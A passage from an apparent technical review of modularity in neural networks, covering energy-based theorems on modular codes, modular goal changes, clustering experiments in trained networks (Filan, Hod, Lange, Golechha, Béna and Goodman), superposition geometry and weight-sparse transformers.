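Suppose a neuron mixes the sources in proportions *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. Replacing it with separate neurons saves energy if:

(min **w**·**s**)² + Σ_{j≠k} *w_j* *w_k* ⟨*s_j* *s_k*⟩ > Σ_j (*w_j* min *s_j*)²

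Here **s** lists the source values, measured from their averages, and each minimum is the lowest value in the data. Angle brackets mean an average over the data. Each source's sign is chosen so that its minimum is at least as close to its average as its maximum is. The first term is the square of the bias that keeps the mixed neuron from going below zero. The second term accounts for correlations between sources. The right-hand side adds up the squared biases of the separate neurons. The best code is fully modular exactly when the inequality holds for every mixture of two or more sources.

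Even strongly correlated sources satisfy the condition as long as every combination of their extremes occurs. For example, suppose one source is −1 for indoor photographs and 1 for outdoor ones, and another is −1 for lamplight and 1 for daylight. The two agree in 99 per cent of photographs, and the exceptions are split evenly between rooms in daylight and streets under lamps.

A neuron for either source alone needs a bias of 1. Its activation is 0 or 2 equally often, so its average squared activation is 2, and the two neurons together use 4 units of energy. A neuron that adds the sources uses 7.96. One that subtracts the second source from the first uses 4.04, because it needs a bias of 2 to avoid going negative when a room is in daylight. The two separate neurons therefore use the least energy, but only slightly less than the subtracting neuron.

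If we delete the photographs of rooms in daylight, which are half a per cent of the data, the difference between the sources can no longer be negative, so the subtracting neuron needs no bias. It then fires only for streets under lamps, and its energy falls to about 0.02. Two separate neurons in its place would use about 200 times as much energy, so the best code is now mixed.

This sensitivity to rare cases comes from the assumption that the network must reproduce every input exactly. Dorrell and colleagues found that a network allowed to trade some accuracy for lower energy ignores very improbable data points. The energy measure matters less. Changing how heavily it counts weights relative to activations does not affect whether the best code is modular. They also extend the result for data with every extreme combination to other measures of activity.

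The theorem also assumes that the layer has more neurons than sources, so each source could have its own neuron. It therefore does not cover layers with fewer neurons than sources, where an exact linear readout of freely varying sources is impossible.

The energy advantage of separate neurons can also be very small. If fur and wheels each appear independently in one photograph in a hundred, and each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, two separate neurons use 0.02 units of energy and one neuron that adds the features uses 0.0202. If the two features never appear together, both arrangements use the same energy.

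Dorrell and colleagues tested the broader idea on nonlinear networks, where the theorem does not strictly apply. In three tasks, they removed corners from the range of the data, so that some extreme combinations never occurred. This made neurons mix sources much more than adding correlations or removing data from the middle of the range did, even when the overall statistical dependence between sources was similar. Recurrent networks that had to produce two waves also mixed them in the same neurons if one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, because such waves never reach certain combinations of extreme values. If the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the networks used separate neurons for each wave.

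In the linear network, a modular code also produces structural modules. The optimal readout connects each neuron only to the output for its own source, so the weight graph splits into disconnected parts. But this happens because the inputs are the sources themselves. In the nonlinear task of locating a single lit pixel, a neuron that represents the pixel's region and a neuron that represents its position within that region both need input from many pixels. Such neurons can each represent a single variable even though their incoming connections overlap heavily.

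Testing the prediction in a real network also requires the right list of variables. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron specialised in one object. When they analysed the same network as if there were only two objects, the neurons for the third appeared to mix the other two. Apparent mixing can therefore come from a variable missing from the analysis.

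### Goal changes that alter one part

Earlier experiments with alternating goals relied on an intuitive idea of a modular change, so the 2022 group defined the term. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be two loss functions, such as the errors on "L and R" and "L or R". The change from *L*₁ to *L*₂ is modular if some network *N*₁ does well on *L*₁, some network *N*₂ does well on *L*₂, and the two networks have identical parameters except in a single submodule. For simplicity, the group took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible loss, and considered only networks with many more parameters than the task requires.

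The retina task meets the definition easily. Suppose the last two hidden neurons in one of Clune and colleagues' networks output the answers for the left and right halves, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The output neuron adds these answers and a bias, and a positive total means yes. With a bias of −1, the total is positive only if both answers are yes, which is "L and R". With a bias of 1, it is positive unless both are no, which is "L or R". So *N*₁ and *N*₂ can differ in a single number, the output neuron's bias.

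The definition requires only that suitable networks exist. The group argued that selection would favour them because a modular network has fewer dimensions to search when the goal changes. The retina task shows how large this reduction can be. Clune and colleagues' networks had 129 adjustable numbers with five possible settings each, or about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The output neuron has only two incoming weights and a bias, or 125 combinations, so even blind trial and error could find the right one quickly. If goals change often, networks that adapt this fast spend more time performing well, so selection should favour them.

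Gradient descent does not search blindly, so it would gain less. The group guessed that close to a minimum, where the loss is shaped like a bowl, search time grows in proportion to something between the square root of the number of dimensions and the number itself. Searching a tenth as many dimensions would then be about three to ten times as fast. They expected a larger advantage farther from a minimum. They had not derived these rates for real networks.

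This argument is about causal separability. *N*₂ can do well only if the parameters it shares with *N*₁ remain useful after the submodule changes. The intervention replaces weights rather than silencing neurons, as ablation does, but in both cases the other mechanisms must keep working when one changes.

A network can be easy to adapt without having clusters. In the rotation network from the previous section, suppose the new goal is to report twice the amount of fur. Doubling the two weights that lead into the fur output is enough. The other six weights, three quarters of the parameters, stay the same, and the wheel output is unaffected. Yet *C* is 0.5, which is chance level, both before and after the change, so an experiment that measured only clusters would miss what makes this network easy to adapt.

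This kind of selection may not require a changing environment. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's 2010 simulation of gene networks, modules evolved when each network had to produce several patterns of gene activity with many genes in common. Such a network must change the activity of some genes during its lifetime without affecting the others, which requires the same kind of independence that changing goals do.

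A reader pointed out a serious weakness in the group's definition. A network can often do its task with a tenth of its parameters. Suppose a network has a thousand parameters and only a hundred affect its output. It could recognise cats with one setting of those hundred and play a simple board game with another, while the other nine hundred stayed the same. If the hundred count as a submodule, the change from cats to board games is modular, and so is nearly any other change. The group considers only networks with many spare parameters, which makes it easier for a change to count as modular in this way.

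They accepted the objection and thought that measuring the information that passes between a submodule and the output might help by showing which parameters matter, but they did not give a revised definition. Such a definition would have to require that the unchanged parameters do useful work on both tasks. This would rule out the cats and the board game but keep the retina, where the detectors for the left and right objects serve both goals. The definition also needs an independent criterion for what counts as a submodule, since otherwise any set of parameters could qualify. Neither problem affects the point that a smaller search is usually faster.

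The group also suggested that networks might become more modular as they grow, even when the goal is fixed. Adding parameters increases the number of interactions between them, and an optimiser may succeed only by making most of these interactions negligible. This would fit the tangled structure of tiny evolved networks. The idea would be easy to test, and the group proposed comparing modularity scores such as *Q* across networks of different sizes. But *Q* measures connections, while the argument is about how much parts causally affect one another.

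The table lists each prediction with the meaning of modularity that its conclusion uses.

| Prediction | Main conditions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating goals produce clusters (Kashtan and Alon) | Goals share subtasks and change often enough; shown in small evolved networks, with one mostly failed replication | Structural modularity |
| Connection costs produce clusters (Clune and colleagues) | Selection for both performance and low cost; the goal may be fixed | Structural modularity |
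| Networks evolved under connection costs adapt faster to a new goal (Clune and colleagues) | The new goal combines the same subtasks differently; the cost remains in force | Causal separability, tested indirectly |
| Each source gets its own neurons (Dorrell and colleagues) | Nonnegative activations, least energy, exact linear readout, more neurons than sources, and a wide enough range of combinations | Representational independence, strict form |
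| Changing goals favour networks that can adapt by altering one submodule (the 2022 group) | Each change is modular, and the goals vary too much for tuning to one switch | Causal separability |
| Larger networks are more modular (the 2022 group) | The optimiser cannot manage interactions among all parameters | Causal separability in the reasoning, structural modularity in the proposed test |

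## Do clusters in the weights carry separate functions?

Alternating goals and connection costs are supposed to produce clusters of neurons. Clusters are interesting mainly because each one might do a separate job, which people could study or change on its own. To test this, some researchers look for clusters in ordinary trained networks and check what each cluster does. Others build clusters into a network and check whether the clusters take on separate jobs.

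### More clustered than chance, yet enmeshed

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing images. They then pruned the networks, deleting weights until only a tenth remained. In some runs they also used dropout, which turns off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

The pruned networks were nearly always more clustered than their shuffled copies. When the researchers divided the digit networks trained with dropout into ten clusters, each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles. The average n-cut was 6.69 for the trained networks and 7.42 for the shuffles. That gap is about 24 times the shuffles' standard deviation of 0.03, which is too large to attribute to chance.

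The same numbers look much less impressive as shares of weight. Suppose we pick one of the *k* clusters at random and follow one of its edges, choosing edges in proportion to their weight. Filan and colleagues show that the probability of leaving the cluster is the n-cut divided by *k*. This probability is 67 per cent for the trained networks and 74 per cent for the shuffles, so training made the clusters tighter, but about two thirds of their weight still led to other clusters.

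Statistical significance depends on how much the shuffled copies differ from one another. Copies of a network with tens of thousands of weights hardly differ, so even a small difference between the network and its copies can be significant. Similarly, a coin that lands heads in 51 per cent of a million tosses is nearly fair, even though that result is 20 standard deviations from what a fair coin would average.

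Golechha and colleagues therefore don't contradict the earlier result when they call the clusters in ordinary networks "highly enmeshed". They divided a layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two clusters and got a *C* of about 0.6, where chance gives 0.5. About 40 per cent of the squared weight ran between the clusters. Some of the small excess over chance may come from the clustering algorithm, which searches for strong connections and would probably score somewhat above 0.5 on shuffled weights too. Grouping neurons by how their connections changed during training gave slightly better clusters, but they were still enmeshed. The small language model Pythia-70m gave similar results.

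*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early report from the same line of work, described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Only one of that paper's ten CIFAR-10 networks was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffles, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. In the 2021 experiments, VGG networks, which have a deep design for recognising images, were usually not more clustered than their shuffles on CIFAR-10 unless training included both dropout and pruning. Several well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were more clustered than their shuffles.

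### What the clusters of ordinary networks do

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters appear when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on images with two digits squeezed side by side. In one task, the digits were unrelated and the network had to report the last digit of their sum. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. Handling the halves separately is more useful in the first task, and the n-cuts of networks trained on it did differ more from those of their shuffles. But their n-cuts were no lower than those of networks trained on the second task, so the results only weakly support a link between clusters and subtasks.

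Clusters can also appear for reasons unrelated to the task. In another experiment, before training, the researchers randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. The trained networks were more clustered than usual and just as accurate. Since the tags were random, the extra clustering came from the starting weights, not from divisions in the task.

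In a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) examined the clusters themselves. They divided image networks into 16 or 32 clusters, split each cluster by layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counted as important if silencing it greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and as coherent if its neurons seemed to work on related things. The researchers measured coherence in several ways, such as building an artificial image to excite the whole group at once and recording how strongly the group responded.

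To find out whether a network had unusually many important groups, they ranked each group against its random counterparts and combined the ranks:

*F* = −(1/*n*) Σ_i log *p_i*

Here *n* is the number of groups and *p_i* is the share of random groups that rank above group *i*, with a small adjustment that keeps it above zero. Groups near the top have a small *p_i* and raise *F* a lot. The value of *F* expected by chance is 0.98.

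For a VGG network trained on ImageNet, *F* was 2.54, and the average group from the weight clusters did about 1.5 times as much damage as a random group. For VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, *F* was 1.50, yet the average group did only about half as much damage as a random one. Both results can hold because a few groups were very important while many others hardly mattered. The method can therefore help find groups worth studying, but an arbitrary cluster from these networks is no more likely to matter than a random group of neurons.

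The results on coherence were mixed too. In the ImageNet VGG networks, a single image could excite the average weight-based group about 9 to 22 per cent more strongly than a random group. In the CIFAR-10 networks, groups from clustering the whole weight graph did worse than random ones on this test. Silencing a cluster responsible for recognising certain classes should hurt performance on those classes far more than on others. In almost every condition, Hod and colleagues found no sign of this, and the damage was often more even across classes than with random groups. They conclude that the groups' work is coherent but not specific to a class. They also caution that importance and coherence are only proxies for whether a group performs a subtask a person could recognise.

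Redundancy may explain why some of the groups are important. Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and found that dropout raised *Q*, calculated from how similarly neurons behave rather than from the weights, more than any other setting they tried. They had expected dropout to make the networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons. Under dropout, neurons had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the next layer still gets the information when one copy is silent, and each set of copies formed a cluster. Lange and colleagues say this has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module. If weight clusters also contain copies, silencing a whole cluster removes all of them, while silencing a random group usually leaves some behind, so a cluster could look important without having a separate function.

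There is also a difficulty in saying when two neurons have the same function. Lange and colleagues compared measures based on what drives a neuron, which they call upstream, with measures based on what the neuron affects, which they call downstream. One upstream measure is the covariance of two neurons' activations *h_i* and *h_j* over many inputs. One downstream measure uses the loss *L*:

*S_ij* = | average of ∂²*L* / ∂*h_i* ∂*h_j* |

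One downstream measure for a pair of neurons is large when the effect on the loss of changing one neuron depends strongly on the other's activation. Another compares the two neurons' effects on the outputs.

Neurons can be grouped by what they respond to (upstream) or by how they affect the output (downstream), and the two groupings can differ. Two neurons that both respond to whiskers are similar upstream, but they differ downstream if one raises the output for "cat" and the other lowers the output for "truck". A third neuron that responds to pointed ears and raises "cat" resembles the first downstream but may have little in common with it upstream. In the trained networks, upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other. Untrained networks showed the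 same split, and training reduced it only slightly. Handwritten digits may not have a natural modular solution, so the two groupings could be closer on other tasks. Still, anyone who claims that a cluster has one function has to specify whether they mean one kind of input or one kind of effect.

### Two modules and an adjustable number of links

In ordinary networks, it is hard to know what the modules ought to be. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, avoided this problem by building a network from two modules and choosing a task that divides neatly between them. Each module was a recurrent network, usually of 25 neurons, with every possible connection inside it. In each direction, the researchers allowed only a fraction *p* of the 625 possible links between modules. They calculated *Q* from the number of connections, ignoring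 their strengths:

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

With all links present, *Q* is 0, and with none it would reach its maximum of 0.5.

In the main experiment, each module received a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could recognise its own digit without help and needed only one bit of information from the other module, whether its digit was odd or even. The network ran for a few time steps so that the modules could exchange signals.

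Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- **Probing:** They froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier to read each digit from one module's activations. A specialized module reveals its own digit and not the other.
- **Ablation:** They trained a single classifier on both modules' activations and then silenced one module. In a specialized network, this destroys the reading of one digit and spares the other.
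- **Correlation:** They held one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how similar a module's activations remained. A specialized module changes little when only the other module's digit changes.

They rescaled each measurement so that 0 meant no link between a module and a digit and 1 meant a perfect one. A module's score was its value for the first digit minus its value for the second, and the network's score was half the gap between the two modules' scores. Suppose a probe on one module reads the first digit correctly 95 per cent of the time and the second digit 50 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the rescaled values are about 0.94 and 0.44, and the module's score is 0.5. If the other module is its mirror image, that module's score is -0.5 and the network's score is 0.5.

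All three measures showed only weak specialization even when *Q* was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. A *Q* of 0.4 would usually count as strongly modular, but in this network it corresponds to *p* = 1/9, or about 69 links in each direction. The network needs far fewer links to send one bit, and training doesn't prevent it from using the rest to share the digits themselves. *Q* compares the number of links between modules with the number inside them, so it doesn't measure what the links carry, which determines how independent the modules are.

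An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), gives a more exact threshold. It used modules of 100 neurons and partly different measures. On two of these, specialization began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction. The third measure finds the 5 per cent of weights that best recognise a given digit and counts how many lie in each module. On this measure, specialization rose from the start but stayed modest until *Q* reached about 0.4. A network could have a *Q* of 0.35 and almost no specialization. The threshold probably depends on the task, as the researchers acknowledge, because their modules needed to exchange only one bit.

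The 2025 experiments then varied the conditions, including how separable the inputs were. Specialization disappeared as Béna and Goodman made it more likely that both modules would receive the same digit. We should partly expect this from the measure itself, because when the digits usually match, a probe can often identify the other module's digit by reading the module's own. Giving the two modules different sets of letters produced a cleaner result. Specialization was stronger than with digits, presumably because learning to read one set helps less with the other.

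Specialization also depended on how scarce links and neurons were. When each module had its own input, the number of links mattered most, because a module could get information about the other input only through them. When both modules saw both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mostly on the number of neurons. In that case, the modules specialized only when they were each too small to recognize both digits. Adding a narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output also increased specialization.

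The way the network combined its modules' answers also affected specialization, though less obviously. In some versions, each module gave its own answer and the network used the more confident one. One module then often took over the decisions and learned both digits, which lowered the score. Béna and Goodman point out that one module deciding while the other supplies information could be a division of labour that their measures don't detect. The modules specialized more when they shared an output.

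Specialization also changed while the network was running. When many links connected the modules, it collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. If the images were noisy and the noise changed at every step, specialization kept falling because each step brought new information to share. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to represent it, including the one that would later receive the other digit. The result of a specialization test can therefore change within a few steps.

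These are tiny networks on artificial tasks, and Béna and Goodman note that they could have missed specialized groups spread across both modules because they measured only the two modules they had built. Their tests also measure what each module represents more than whether the original network still works when damaged. For instance, if both modules represent both digits, the specialization score is zero, although the network might still work with one module removed.

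Even so, the results help explain why connection costs worked so well in the retina experiments. Those networks had at most fourteen hidden neurons, the cost kept connections scarce, and every combination of left and right patterns occurred. Béna and Goodman found specialization under similar conditions. A large network with many spare neurons and connections may meet none of these conditions, even if its weights form visible clusters.

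### Training clusters into a network

Golechha and colleagues forced clusters to appear by rewarding them during training. To the usual prediction loss, they added a term that falls as *C* rises:

*L* = *L*_prediction − *λC*

The number *λ*, set to 40, controls how strongly training favors clustering. The researchers divided the neurons of the chosen layers into four equal blocks in advance, without looking for natural groups, and training weakened the connections between blocks. A small network similar to a language model learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, with all of its components completely clustered.

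They then tested whether each cluster in a layer was sufficient for a task, by leaving only that cluster on, and whether it was necessary, by switching only that cluster off. A cluster can be sufficient but not necessary, for example if another cluster also recognises trucks, or necessary but not sufficient, if it supplies only one essential detail.

| Model and task | With the clusterability loss | Without it |
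|---|---|---|
| Image network, CIFAR-10 | Clusters specialize in classes; one is both sufficient and necessary for trucks | Groups of neurons specialize in classes too |
| Gemma, chemistry questions | Hardly any specialization by category, and lower performance | Hardly any specialization by category |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | Most examples solvable by only one or two of the four clusters alone | Many examples solvable by three or four groups alone |

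Sparse wiring can't have produced the class specialization in the image network, because the ordinary network, whose groups had strong connections between them, showed it as well. This also fits Hod and colleagues' result that weight clusters were no more class-specific than random groups. The comparison with the ordinary network is essential because a cluster that is necessary for recognising trucks, and can recognise them alone, otherwise looks like a module.

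In the language models, the categories of question did not match the clusters at all. Golechha and colleagues suggest that specialization may depend on whether a model's features are localized, and that their clusters may be at the wrong scale. Their method also clusters each weight matrix separately, so unless the clusters line up from layer to layer, one cluster can receive signals from all the clusters before it.

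They take the GPT-2 result as a sign of some specialization on individual examples, but it could also mean only that each cluster had become weaker on its own. For 80 per cent of the examples, no single cluster in one layer of the clustered model was enough. Suppose each of the four clusters could handle a random 5.4 per cent of examples, with no specialization. For about 80 per cent of examples, no cluster would be enough, and for roughly nine in ten of the rest, exactly one would be. So the reported pattern is not good evidence that different clusters handle different kinds of text.

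The clearest benefit of clustering was smaller circuits. For each class of image, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising it and counted the parameters that remained. The circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network were on average 61 per cent larger than those in the clustered one. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections could not account for the difference, and training must have rearranged the rest of the computation. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but this experiment does not show whether the circuits for different classes overlap less. The researchers ran it only on small image networks because the method requires a lot of computation.

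### What a cluster is evidence of

If no connections run between two clusters in any layer, the wiring alone guarantees that silencing one will not change the activations of the other. The two clusters may still do the same job, because unconnected clusters with the same inputs can each learn the whole task. Even one connection between them removes the guarantee, as in the network with the switch.

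Ordinary trained networks are far from this extreme. A cluster in one of them could come from a division in the task, redundant neurons, or the starting weights, so it is at best a reason to run further tests. The most useful test would be to silence the cluster, compare the damage with that from silencing random groups of the same size, and check whether the network's other abilities survive.

Failing to find clusters is even weaker evidence about function. The search may miss clusters that exist. When Filan and colleagues repeated their experiments with only two clusters, no network was significantly more clustered than its shuffled versions, although they had found significant clustering with four, seven and ten. Even a correct negative result applies only to groups of neurons. The rotation network has chance-level clustering, yet one can remove fur without disturbing wheels. Finding no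 clusters is therefore evidence against the prediction that connection costs or changing goals will shape the wiring, but not against the prediction that selection favours networks whose parts can change independently.

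## What does superposition do to weight clusters and to representations?

The rotation network could keep its two features at right angles. When a network has more features than neurons, some feature directions must overlap, so the features can't all be independent in this way. How much independence remains depends on how often features occur together and how the network arranges them. An example with five features and two neurons illustrates why.

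### Five features on two neurons

Suppose the five features in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found are fur, wheels, snow, text and leaves, in that order, and each direction has length one. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, so there are only two sizes of overlap:

cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809

A photograph containing only fur gives readings of 1 for fur, 0.309 each for wheels and leaves, and −0.809 each for snow and text. Shi and colleagues review a classical lower bound on this kind of overlap. For *n* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct directions is at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 7.5, which is the pentagon's total, so rearranging the directions can't reduce it.

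No split of the neurons separates the features either. With two neurons, the only split puts one in each group. Suppose fur lies along the first neuron's axis. Silencing the second neuron makes snow indistinguishable from text, and wheels from leaves. Silencing the first deletes fur and puts the other four features on one line. Rotating the pentagon doesn't help, because at most one of the five directions can lie along an axis, and the rest use both neurons.

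The clusterability score *C* could mislead us here because we chose the groups after looking at the weights. If we group fur, snow and text with the first neuron and wheels and leaves with the second, about 82 per cent of the squared weight lies inside the two clusters. Five directions drawn at random, and also grouped after looking at their weights, would average about 82 per cent too.

The outputs can still be right most of the time. With only fur present, the ReLU removes the two negative readings and a negative bias removes the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers the reading for fur, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. Making each direction about 20 per cent longer multiplies all the readings by 1.447, and a bias of −0.447 then leaves 1 for fur and 0 for everything else. The trained networks made the same kind of adjustment. The disadvantage is that faint features,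 those with values below 0.309 in this example, produce no output.

The table gives the outputs with this bias when each feature is either fully present or absent.

| In the photograph | Fur | Wheels | Snow | Text | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and wheels | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and snow | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When fur and wheels appear together, the network detects the right features, but its outputs for them are too strong. When fur and snow appear together, it detects neither and outputs wheels instead, because the wheel direction lies between the other two.

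The representations are therefore not strictly independent, since the reading for fur depends on what else is in the photograph. How often this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is independently active with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of the other four accompanies fur is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. This is 3.9 per cent when each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, 18.5 per cent at 5 per cent, and 93.8 per cent at 50 per cent. At 1 per cent, fur appears alone in about 96 of every 100 photographs that contain it, and the reading is correct in all of those. At 50 per cent, it appears alone in only about 6 of every 100, so very little independence remains.

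These are averages over ordinary photographs, but someone who wants to fool the network can choose one with both fur and snow. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause errors.

A large layer has far more features than the pentagon, so each feature can overlap with many more others. If a feature overlapped with a hundred others, each active 1 per cent of the time, at least one of them would be active on 63 per cent of inputs. But the overlaps can be much smaller than in the pentagon, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The main limit is therefore how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Garg and colleagues for a single linear readout that must recover every feature to within an error *ε* when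 at most *k* out of *n* features are active. A width on the order of *k*² log *n* / *ε*² is enough, and no design can reduce the dependence on *k* by much. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features takes roughly four times as many neurons, while squaring the number of stored features takes only twice as many.

Sparsity reduces errors in reading features more than it reduces the side effects of deleting them. In the rotation network, an experimenter can delete the fur direction without affecting wheels. In the pentagon, deleting everything along the fur direction also removes part of the other features, however rarely fur occurs. For a photograph of only snow, the outputs are then 0.36 for wheels and only 0.05 for snow. The experimenter can avoid this by subtracting only the amount of fur given by the fur output, which is zero when the photograph shows only snow. This method works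 for the same reason the readings do, and like them it fails when several features occur together.

### Which features end up sharing

Real features don't occur independently. An image of an animal tends to contain fur, ears and eyes together, and an image of a building contains corners, windows and doors. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with correlated sets, whose features are all active or all inactive on any given input, and anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time.

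With two correlated pairs and two dimensions, the networks put the members of each pair at right angles, so features that occur together didn't interfere. With two anticorrelated pairs, they put the members of each pair in opposite directions. This does no harm, because the input that would cause confusion never occurs. As in the range theorem, it matters which combinations occur.

When three correlated pairs of features had to share two dimensions, they could not all be at right angles, and the features in each pair ended up side by side. As the features became less sparse, the two in a pair began to merge, and the network kept their sum, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and dropped their difference. The representation still indicated that a pair was present but not how much each feature contributed, so there were no separate values to protect.

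A larger experiment used two correlated sets of ten features each and a layer of ten dimensions. Within each set, the directions were nearly at right angles, so each set filled the whole space by itself and all the superposition was between the sets. If one set represents animals and the other buildings, the network can read each animal feature almost independently when only animal features are active. But an experimenter can't delete the animal features alone, because deleting the dimensions they occupy would delete the building features too. The same layer can therefore have good representational independence on ordinary inputs and poor causal separability.

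Superposition can also produce the opposite arrangement, with separate groups and overlap only inside each one. Five features in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to it. The three features of the triangle interfere with one another, as do the two in the pair, but nothing in one group affects a reading in the other. Elhage and colleagues look for such groups with a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets:

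*D_i* = |*W_i*|² / Σ_j (*Ŵ_i* · *W_j*)²

Here *W_j* is the direction of feature *j*, and *Ŵ_i* is *W_i* rescaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. Each feature gets 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon, so a triangle and a pair together use 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions. In a network trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at fractions like these. This suggests that the network had divided them into small, mutually perpendicular groups, which limit how many features can interfere at once.

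Superposition can thus leave block structure between groups while removing it within them, and such blocks can be perfect clusters of neurons. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's features rarer, and the pentagon gradually deformed. Once that feature was about two and a half times as rare as the others, the best solution switched to two pairs of opposite features at right angles to each other, and the rare feature was lost. If each pair lies along one neuron's axis, the weight graph splits into two unconnected parts and *C* is 1, although four features still share two neurons. But, as in the rotation network, turning the same two pairs by 45 degrees lowers *C* to 0.5 without changing how the features are arranged relative to each other.

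In the toy networks, correlated features tended to be in different blocks and anticorrelated features in the same block, so these blocks are probably not the modules that people hope to find. A block is likely to contain features that seldom appear together, such as fur and windows, while the features that make up an animal are spread across several blocks. Deleting one block might remove fur and windows but leave ears.

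We also don't know how far the geometry carries over to other networks. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that it partly reflects their toy model. Shi and colleagues note that a related model by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a different loss, favours one large block in cases where the ReLU model forms many small ones. So superposition permits perpendicular blocks and certain losses encourage them, but we can't assume that a language model has them without measuring.

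### What mixed neurons do not prove

The pentagon and the rotation network both have polysemantic neurons, but only the pentagon has superposition. Elhage and colleagues distinguish such cases using the matrix *W*ᵀ*W*, which lists the overlap of every feature with every other. A linear representation is in superposition if this matrix has no inverse. The pentagon's matrix is five-by-five but has rank two, so it has no inverse. The rotation network's is the identity matrix, which is its own inverse.

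Neurons can also mix features because the computation calls for a mixture. A network that has to multiply *x* by *y* can use the identity

*xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²] / 4

with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. Every one of these neurons responds to both *x* and *y*, yet there are only two variables and plenty of neurons. Someone who tested the neurons by varying one input at a time would call them all polysemantic, and would be wrong to infer that the network had run out of room.

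Mixed neurons may even be a reasonable basis for describing a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons) are as sparse a basis as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. They use this result to trace circuits directly through neurons. If the result holds widely, the difficulty of labeling a typical neuron would be a weaker reason to look for modules elsewhere than many researchers assume.

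A harder problem is that whether a layer has superposition depends on what we call a feature. Suppose six neurons represent the colour and shape of a single object, with one neuron each for red, blue, green, circle, square and triangle. If each colour and shape is a feature, there are six features in six dimensions and no superposition. But we could also count the nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square", as the features. Their directions overlap, since "red circle" and "red square" both use the red neuron, and a ReLU can still recover each combination exactly by adding the two relevant neurons and subtracting 1. By Shi and colleagues' two conditions, overlap and recovery, the same layer then has nine features in superposition in six dimensions.

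Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions of a feature and use one they admit is slightly circular, which is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. Some of what a network computes may not fit this definition. For instance, a variable that counts how often the network has repeated a step doesn't correspond to any property of the input. A network that always moves a chess knight legally also need not have a direction for the rule, which could be implicit in many narrower learned behaviors. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curved surfaces and some concepts in several dimensions.

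Interference is still real, since the photograph with fur and snow leads to the wrong answer whatever we call the features. But whether a network has "more features than dimensions" depends on more than the network itself, so anyone who uses this as an objection to modularity should name the variables that are supposed to be independent.

### Training with very few connections

In the evolutionary experiments, a penalty on connections produced clusters in networks of a couple of dozen neurons. A feature that can use only a few connections is also less able to spread over many neurons, so a similar pressure might reduce superposition in larger networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer is the standard design for language models, in which MLP layers alternate with attention heads that copy information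 from earlier words to later ones. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and limited the number of connections directly instead of adding a penalty. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers also kept only about one activation in four, so the limit on weights was not the only pressure towards simplicity.

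They then gave the models 20 simple tasks that each involved choosing between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well when every other part of the network was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Freezing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This result alone does not show that the models could still do the other tasks.

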